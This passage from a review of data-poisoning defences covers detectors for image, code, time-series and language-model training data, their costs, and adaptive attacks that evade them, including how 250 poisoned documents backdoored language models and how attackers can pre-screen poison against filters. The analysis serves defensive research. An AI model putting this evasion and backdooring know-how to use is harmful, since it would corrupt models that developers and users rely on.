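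One change to the attack could defeat all four detectors because they rely on the same kind of evidence. After the change, poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to draw the best boundary between them. A better detector might be able to use that difference, but it would have to find it without the labels.

Evading the detectors also made the attacks harder to carry out. The blended attack needed another 150 correctly labelled images, and the patch attack needed another 300. The blended attack's success rate fell to 76.5%, from 89.0% for the ordinary version. Adding more correctly labelled images reduced it further, to 56.5% with 450. The attacker could not compensate by sending much more poison, because the attacks became considerably easier to detect at around 1,000 mislabelled images.

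Using less poison was not enough to hide an ordinary blended-trigger attack from SPECTRE. When only 50 images carried the trigger, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

### Poisoned code without a trigger

Some attacks are hard for these detectors to find even when they are not tailored to any filter. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied one that has no trigger. Each training example pairs a task description with a Python program. The attacker keeps the description but replaces the secure program with a vulnerable one that does the same job.

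Improta fine-tuned three models on about 1,200 examples and tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep. Semgrep, a static analyser, needs no trained model and searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. The table gives the best spectral-signature result across the three models.

| Poisoned share | Spectral signatures, F1 | Semgrep, F1 | Semgrep, recall | Semgrep, precision |
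|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 58% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 61% | 54% |
| 15% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 61% | 68% |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.70 | 62% | 80% |

Even at a 20% poisoning rate, spectral signatures found only a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples they flagged were clean. Activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.40. The method without a setup stage was therefore the most accurate, and it can check each program as it arrives.

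Semgrep's precision probably rose because there was more poison to find and because the poisoned programs seem to have replaced secure ones that Semgrep had often flagged by mistake. It raised 91 false alarms on clean data but 38 after Improta poisoned 240 examples. This suggests it had flagged about 53 of the 240 secure originals, or 22%, compared with 4% of the other programs. Semgrep may be reacting partly to security-related code in general.

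An attacker could easily adapt to this filter by running Semgrep first and submitting only the programs that pass. In the 20% test, 91 of the 240 poisoned programs passed even without this screening. The dataset was also small, and the models were much smaller than current code generators.

### An adaptive test of GradSentry

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry, their gradient-based filter for language-model training data, against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker added ordinary sentences to each question and began each answer with part of the correct answer, so that more of the gradient would come from normal text.

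GradSentry caught every poisoned example on all four datasets at both strengths of the attack. It cut the attack's success rate to zero, from between 66% and almost 100% without the filter. F1 was about 72% on WebQA and at least 97.5% on the other datasets, almost the same as against ordinary attacks.

This is encouraging, but the attack was fairly weak. It lowered the score only indirectly, and the answers still ended with the same malicious phrase. A stronger attacker would search directly for poison with a low score. Zhao and colleagues expect that to be difficult because text cannot be changed in tiny steps, and they limit their claim to the attack they tested.

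The spam experiments show how much more damage a direct search can do. An older attack, not designed to account for the loss filter, raised the error on Enron to only 10.0% when the defender used that filter. A version designed to account for it raised the error to 23.7%, even against the filter that limited it most.

### Why a few missed examples can matter

Recall alone may not predict whether an attack survives filtering. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested 28 settings of the spectral filter against nine attacks on code models. Across all 252 tests, recall had a rank correlation of 0.31 with protection from the attack, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. The amount of poison left seems to matter more than the share caught. A filter with 90% recall leaves ten times as much poison if the attacker sends ten times as much.

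Results also depended heavily on settings. The usual settings were not the best against six of the nine attacks, and in one case better settings reduced the attack success rate after filtering from 100% to 4.3%. However, the best settings depended on the poisoning rate and the type of trigger, which a defender does not know in advance. Finding them by experiment was also slow, because the 252 tests took 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs.

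The few poisoned examples that a filter misses are most worrying if the number an attack needs does not grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues found this pattern in language-model experiments, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents on both their smallest and largest models, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

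The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the model had seen. In total, they trained 72 models, with three runs for each combination of settings. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Since 100 poisoned documents were too few for this attack to work, a filter can be reasonably sure of stopping it by letting through no more than 100. If the attacker inserts m documents, that requires a recall of at least 1 − 100/m, which is 60% for 250 documents, 80% for 500 and 98% for 5,000.

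The defender's work still grows with the dataset, while the attacker would need the same 250 documents for the largest model as for the smallest. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 1,700 each. At that length, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would make up about 155 million documents, and the smallest model's 12 billion about 7 million. A filter that takes 30 milliseconds per document would need 54 days on one worker to process the larger dataset and two and a half days for the smaller. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would discard about 1.5 million clean documents from the larger dataset and 70,000 from the smaller.

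The finding comes from a backdoor that only made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety guardrails. The researchers tested the backdoor straight after pretraining, and later training might weaken it. An attacker also has to get the chosen documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than writing enough of them. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) continues work on these questions and includes experiments with language models of four sizes and varying shares of poison.

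Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data. This argument is good when the defender can check a fixed dataset slowly and carefully, but weaker for a service that retrains every few hours. The attacker can then see how each new version behaves and adjust the next batch of poison, while the defender has only minutes to check that batch.

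### False security or a higher price

Koh and colleagues warn that defences tested only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security". The results for SPECTRE support this. It removed 100% of one attack and none of another, so an operator who saw only the first result might reasonably stop looking for other protection.

A filter can still be worth running if it stops less skilled attackers and makes the attack harder for the rest, but the extra computing they need is often a small obstacle. To reach 17% error on Enron, the fastest of Koh and colleagues' attacks took 27 seconds on two processor cores, although the other two took 28 minutes and almost five hours.

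Getting the necessary information is probably harder. The attacker in these tests knew exactly how the defender would train the model. When the defender instead used a different loss function or trained for only one pass, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage significantly. This filter may therefore work better for a defender who keeps the training method secret, though secrecy is a fragile protection.

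Evasion can also weaken an attack, as with the adaptive blended trigger and the attack designed to evade ProtegoFed, which hardly ever succeeded even without a filter.

On balance, the evidence favours running fast filters. The centroid filter takes very little time and rules out the crudest and most damaging poison. But its recall in ordinary tests is not a reliable estimate of its recall against an attacker who has studied it.

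### Whether slower filters hold up better

Few studies measure both speed and robustness. Koh and colleagues timed their attacks but not the filters. Zhao and colleagues timed three filters but ran the adaptive attack only against their own.

How hard a filter is to evade seems to depend more on the type of evidence it uses than on how much computing it does. The available comparisons give no sign that extra computing helps. SPECTRE analyses network features more carefully than the spectral signatures method does, but an attacker who can change those features can mislead both. A more thorough filter also does not help against accumulative poisoning if it inspects only a clean final batch.

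Running several filters together takes more time and may not help if they share a weakness. Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to pass all five filters at once. Combining different types of evidence looks more promising for code, where an attacker would need programs that pass the static analyser and also have ordinary features in the model. Improta suggests static analysis as a first stage but did not test such a combination.

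For simple classifiers, an operator short of time therefore seems to lose little robustness by choosing the centroid filter over nearest neighbours. For language models, it is not yet known whether slower filters are harder to evade. CUBE and GraCeFul took up to five times as long as GradSentry on the same data, but there are no results for them against the adaptive attack.

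## Experiments on ways to save time

A defender who wants a slow detector's accuracy but can't wait for its results can run it on only the most suspicious examples, reuse earlier computation, postpone the training or the cleaning, or check where data came from instead of what they contain. Some of these options reduce the total work, while others only move it to a more convenient time.

### A fast screen before a slow check

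In staged screening, a fast detector scores every example and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate detector. If the fast screen takes c₁ seconds per example, the slow check takes c₂, and the screen flags a share f of the data, the average time per example is

c₁ + f·c₂

The defender removes an example only if both detectors flag it, so the recall of the combination is

r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the screen's recall and r₂ is the slow check's recall on the poisoned examples that reach it. When poison is rare, nearly everything the screen flags is clean, so f is close to the screen's false positive rate.

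In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed a defence with two such stages. It inspects a trained model instead of training data, but the same arithmetic applies. The fast screen, Steps, takes images known to be clean and searches for changes that make the model mislabel them. In a class with a backdoor, the labels flip unusually quickly. The slow check, DMS, compares the model with one trained only on clean data, uses the differences to narrow the search to part of the image, and reconstructs the trigger there.

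The table shows the measured seconds per image on a consumer GPU and the resulting averages if the screen flags 5% or 20% of images.

| Dataset | Steps | DMS | Average, 5% flagged | Average, 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.14 | 2.51 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.27 | 22.12 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| PubFig (faces) | 0.53 | 541.26 | 28 | 109 |

On GTSRB, running DMS only on the 5% of images flagged by a faster screen makes the average time per image 16 times shorter than running DMS on all of them. The screen flags whole classes, and two of the 43 classes would be about 5%. Flagging 5% limits the speedup to a factor of 20, even if the screen takes no time. If a language-model judge took 45 seconds per example, running it on the flagged 5% would add more than two seconds to the average.

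Flagged images also take longer than the average, at over 22 seconds each on GTSRB. An attacker could add to the delay by sending harmless examples that look suspicious. Raising the flagged share from 5% to 20% would more than triple the work, and a system with little spare capacity would fall behind.

Staging can also lower recall. Against a BadNets backdoor on GTSRB, Steps identified 83% of the poisoned classes and DMS 98%. The 98% presumably comes from running DMS on every class, because running it only after Steps would miss any poisoned class that Steps had passed as clean. The combination's recall must lie between 81% and 83%, depending on how far the two stages' misses overlap. Against a wave pattern spread over the whole image, DMS took 82 times as long as Steps, and its recall was 83% compared with 85% for Steps.

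A screen should therefore flag generously. A false alarm costs the defender one slow check, while a missed example goes straight into training.

### Two stages on 410 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied staged filtering to a full pretraining dataset. The filter removes dangerous knowledge, in this case text on subjects related to biological weapons, and does not detect poisoned data.

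The fast screen is a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents containing at least two of them go to ModernBERT, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained to recognise the unwanted subjects. The list flagged 8.4% of about 410 million documents. On test data it caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That is acceptable for a screen because ModernBERT checks every flagged document.

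The classifier then restored most of the harmless documents. With its threshold at 0.5, the filter discarded only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and returned about nine in ten of those flagged to the dataset. O'Brien and colleagues used much stricter settings in their main experiments because they preferred to discard too much rather than too little.

Building and running the two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About 70% of that went to setup, in which larger language models produced the keyword list and labelled or rewrote documents to train the classifier. Applying the filter took the rest, about 0.25% of the model's training computation. A defender could reuse the filter on a second dataset without repeating the setup, as long as the unwanted subjects stayed the same.

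These percentages count arithmetic operations on GPUs, and filtering probably took a much larger share of the time. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. If training ran at 400 trillion operations a second on each GPU, a plausible rate for this hardware, it took about 22,000 GPU-hours. Filtering would then have used 13% as many GPU-hours as training. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, and the GPUs may have spent much of the run waiting for data.

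The result is encouraging about scale, but it does not show how well staging would work against attackers, because the people who wrote these biology documents were not trying to avoid a keyword list. Someone planting a backdoor could leave out every listed word, and the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used need not share any subject. Staging would work equally well against poison only if a fast screen could reach 98% recall against an attacker who had studied it, which the attacks by Koh and colleagues on simple filters make doubtful.

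### Reusing comparisons

Comparison-based detectors can save time by storing comparisons that do not change. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence whose comparisons could be stored this way. It protects models that forecast time series, such as traffic readings from many road sensors. The attacker overwrites short stretches of some sensors' data with a trigger followed by a false pattern, so the model learns to forecast that pattern whenever the trigger appears.

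Poisoned stretches resemble one another, so their nearest neighbours are unusually close. TIMEGUARD scores each window of readings by its average distance from its K nearest neighbours on the same sensor:

S(xᵢ) = (1/K) Σⱼ (1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here r is a correlation that gives most weight to the point where the past readings end and the forecast begins. Training starts with windows that have distant neighbours and whose past a model can reconstruct from their future. As training proceeds, the method adds windows with a low error from among those whose neighbours are still distant.

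At each update, TIMEGUARD recomputes the average distances using only the windows it has not admitted, because a growing share of those windows are poisoned. But the correlations depend only on the raw readings, so a defender could compute them once and look them up at each update, even as the model changes. A detector that compares gradients cannot reuse them as easily because they change with the model, which is why ProtegoFed ties its one-time check to the starting model.

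The largest dataset covers a year of readings from 2,352 sensors over 35,040 time steps. If 60% of the time steps are used for training, comparing every pair of windows on each sensor takes about 520 billion correlations. Storing them all at four bytes each would take about two terabytes, so a defender would probably keep only a list of each window's closest neighbours.

The defence increased average training time from 2,134 to 3,372 seconds (1.58 times as long) on the PEMS03 traffic dataset, and from 6,310 to 22,259 seconds (3.53 times as long) on the largest dataset. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the extra time on PEMS03 mainly to the method's several stages and to computing the neighbour distances, so reusing correlations could save only part of it.

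TIMEGUARD took extra time, but it did provide protection. Under the strongest attack on PEMS03, forecasts missed the attacker's intended pattern by an average of 14.2 without a defence and 39.3 with TIMEGUARD. Error on ordinary data rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. Spectral signatures increased the distance from the attacker's pattern only to 15.2, probably because they judge whole windows across all sensors, most of which are clean. When the attacker made the poisoned stretches less alike, TIMEGUARD still doubled the distance, from 15.3 to 30.6.

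On a stream, the operator has to compare each new window only with the stored ones. For the largest dataset, that is about 49 million correlations per time step. With 24 readings in a window, this takes one or two billion multiply-adds, which a fast processor can do in well under a second. The readings arrive every 15 minutes, so there is ample time. But the operator also has to store the new windows, so the collection grows unless old windows are deleted.

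Another way to save time is to search for neighbours less thoroughly. In *TraceGuard*, Li and colleagues use exact search only for small collections of image-text pairs. For larger ones they build an HNSW index, which links similar examples so that a search can move towards near neighbours without visiting most of the data. Exact search over 600,000 examples would compare 180 billion pairs. With the index, running time did not grow with the square of the number of examples in tests on collections of up to about 600,000. Examining the neighbours and selecting suspects still took substantial time after the features were ready, so faster search removes only part of the running time.

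### Holding data back

If a detector cannot finish before the next update, the operator can train on older data and let new data wait. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), provide a way to reason about such delays. Most analyses limit how many examples an attacker can poison, but a person who can post text online can usually post more of it. Wang and Feizi limit the attacker's time instead, with two measures:

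- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Both rely on timestamps that record when data became available, which an attacker cannot backdate.

Their defence trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24 models. Suppose 20 models vote for the correct answer and four for another. An attack that began seven months ago can have corrupted at most seven models. Even if all seven change their votes from the correct answer to the other one, the correct answer wins by 13 votes to 11, however many examples the attacker added. Cretu and colleagues used the same principle on network traffic, with each voting model trained on a three-hour slice.

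Wang and Feizi tested the defence on predicting the categories of 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017. For a sizable share of the test headlines, they could prove that no attack begun in the last 8 to 11 months would change the prediction. The same held for attacks lasting up to 6 to 9 months. Training takes little extra time because the operator trains one new model a month and keeps the old ones.

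This vote limits the influence of recent data without withholding any. Wang and Feizi suggest that slowing an attack could also let detectors work on more data, though they did not test this. For example, if an operator receives 10 examples a second and holds them all back for a day, the detector can compare 864,000 examples at once. If one in 1,000 is poisoned, the day's data contains about 864 poisoned examples, so a comparison-based detector would have a group to find instead of the average of one in a batch of 1,000.

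A delay lets the operator size the system for average traffic instead of bursts, lets a slow check finish before training, and gives people time to report an attack. It does not reduce the computing needed, and a patient attacker can make up for a one-day delay by starting a day earlier.

The drawback is that the model learns from older data. A model trained on the latest month of headlines classified 59.0% of world news correctly, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%. These models all had the latest month's data, so the figures do not measure the effect of a delay directly, but they suggest that waiting would reduce accuracy most on subjects that change quickly.

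### Training first and repairing later

The opposite approach is to train on new data immediately and later undo the effects of any poisoned examples that a slower check finds. Retraining from scratch without those examples seems to be the most dependable repair, but it can take longer than the original check would have. Machine unlearning is meant to reach the same result faster by adjusting the existing model.

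Even retraining can fail if the defender has identified only some of the poison, because the rest teaches the new model the same trigger, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used, and the slow check found 70% of them. The retraining data would still contain 300, more than the 250 that were enough for the backdoor. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues on the same difficulty.

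Schoepf and Foster try to remove the trigger's effect from the model itself, using whatever poisoned examples the defender has found. Their method lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the unlearning method it builds on. This is a useful improvement, because a repair that lowers accuracy by over 5% would be hard to accept after every false alarm.

Unlearning is unreliable even when the defender knows exactly which examples are poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tests this case on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels and backdoors. One unlearning method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000. Success varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. An operator would therefore have to test each repair, which also takes time.

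Sun and colleagues had much better results with a method that needs no poisoned examples. They reconstruct the trigger, add it to clean images, and train the model to give those images their correct labels. On GTSRB, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.13% for a BadNets trigger and 2.6% for the wave pattern, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The repair depends on reconstructing the trigger well, which took 22 seconds per image. It also works only on backdoors, so it would not correct a model that had learned from flipped labels without a trigger.

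In forecasting, repairing a model after training worked less well than TIMEGUARD, which chooses its data during training. Nguyen and colleagues tested three methods that continue training on clean data, two of which also prune or otherwise restructure what the model has learned. Against the strongest attack on PEMS03, these raised the distance from the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to between 18.2 and 19.7, about half of what TIMEGUARD achieved. The three methods also need data known to be clean, which the operator of a contaminated feed may not have.

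An attacker can slow down the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially designed data and then ask for its removal. Some unlearning methods remove data with a quick approximate update, but do more work when the approximation is poor. The attacker's data forces this extra work, so an operator who relies on fast repair could face delays.

Repair also leaves people using the poisoned model until the operator notices the attack, finds the poisoned examples and fixes the model. Noticing the attack may take by far the longest if ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor. Wang and Feizi suggest combining repair with their time-based defence. If an attack takes months to succeed and the operator can undo it within days, the attacker has little time to exploit it. This does not help with models whose weights are public, because a developer cannot recall the copies that others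 have already downloaded, as O'Brien and colleagues note.

### Checking where data came from

All the methods so far look for signs of poison in the data or the model. A device can instead prove that a reading came from its own sensor and that nothing altered it afterwards. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built such a system, called SLAPP, for small devices such as electricity meters (*Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, 2024).

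It uses a protected area of the processor that ordinary software cannot read or change. Each operation, such as taking a reading or training on the stored readings, goes through these steps:

1. The server sends a signed request with a new random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The protected area checks the request and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the device's program memory.
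3. The device runs the requested program. The protected area compares the stored readings with the hash it saved after the previous operation, and saves a new hash if the program changes them.
4. The protected area signs the result together with the random number and the program's fingerprint.
5. The server accepts the result only if the signature and fingerprint are correct.

The server can thus confirm, without seeing any of the readings, that the expected program trained on genuine ones. Without this confirmation, a malicious client could skip the client-side filtering and send a false report.

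Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested this defence on a board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of memory, which trained a very small network to forecast electricity use. Local training on roughly 3 to 14 months of hourly readings took about 23 seconds, and the proof added about 0.6 seconds, or 2.6%. In a comparison with other defences, the overhead was around 3%. The server took less than a second to check the proofs and combine the models from 500 devices.

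The 3% covers only training. Each reading also needs its own proof, which takes about 0.68 seconds, nearly all of it spent hashing the program memory. In a trial with five days of hourly readings, the 120 proofs would take 82 seconds, while training took three seconds. An hourly meter has ample time for this. A motion sensor that takes a reading every 20 milliseconds could not prove each one, and even one proof per two-second window would keep this processor busy about a third of the time. With a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, a proof takes around 20 seconds.

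Within its limits, the method avoids the usual trade-off between recall and false positives. It requires no threshold and no batch of other examples, and it does not depend on what the poison looks like. In simulated attacks, it detected both a device that altered its stored readings before training and one that altered the trained model before sending it.

But a proof of origin only shows that the sensor reported what it measured. Someone who holds a heater next to a thermometer gets a valid proof for a misleading temperature. A camera would also certify a photograph of a stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it, and its proof would not show whether someone later gave the photograph the wrong label. The method also assumes that the attacker does not tamper with the hardware and that the approved program has no exploitable bugs. It helps little with text that people write, because a keyboard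 can prove which keys someone pressed but not whether they meant to poison the data.

For physical attacks, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest adding a server-side rule, such as one from the Krum family, that limits the influence of unusual updates. The proofs would stop software from forging data on any number of devices, so the rule would only have to handle sensors fed false inputs and altered hardware. Such a rule works only if the physically attacked devices remain a minority.
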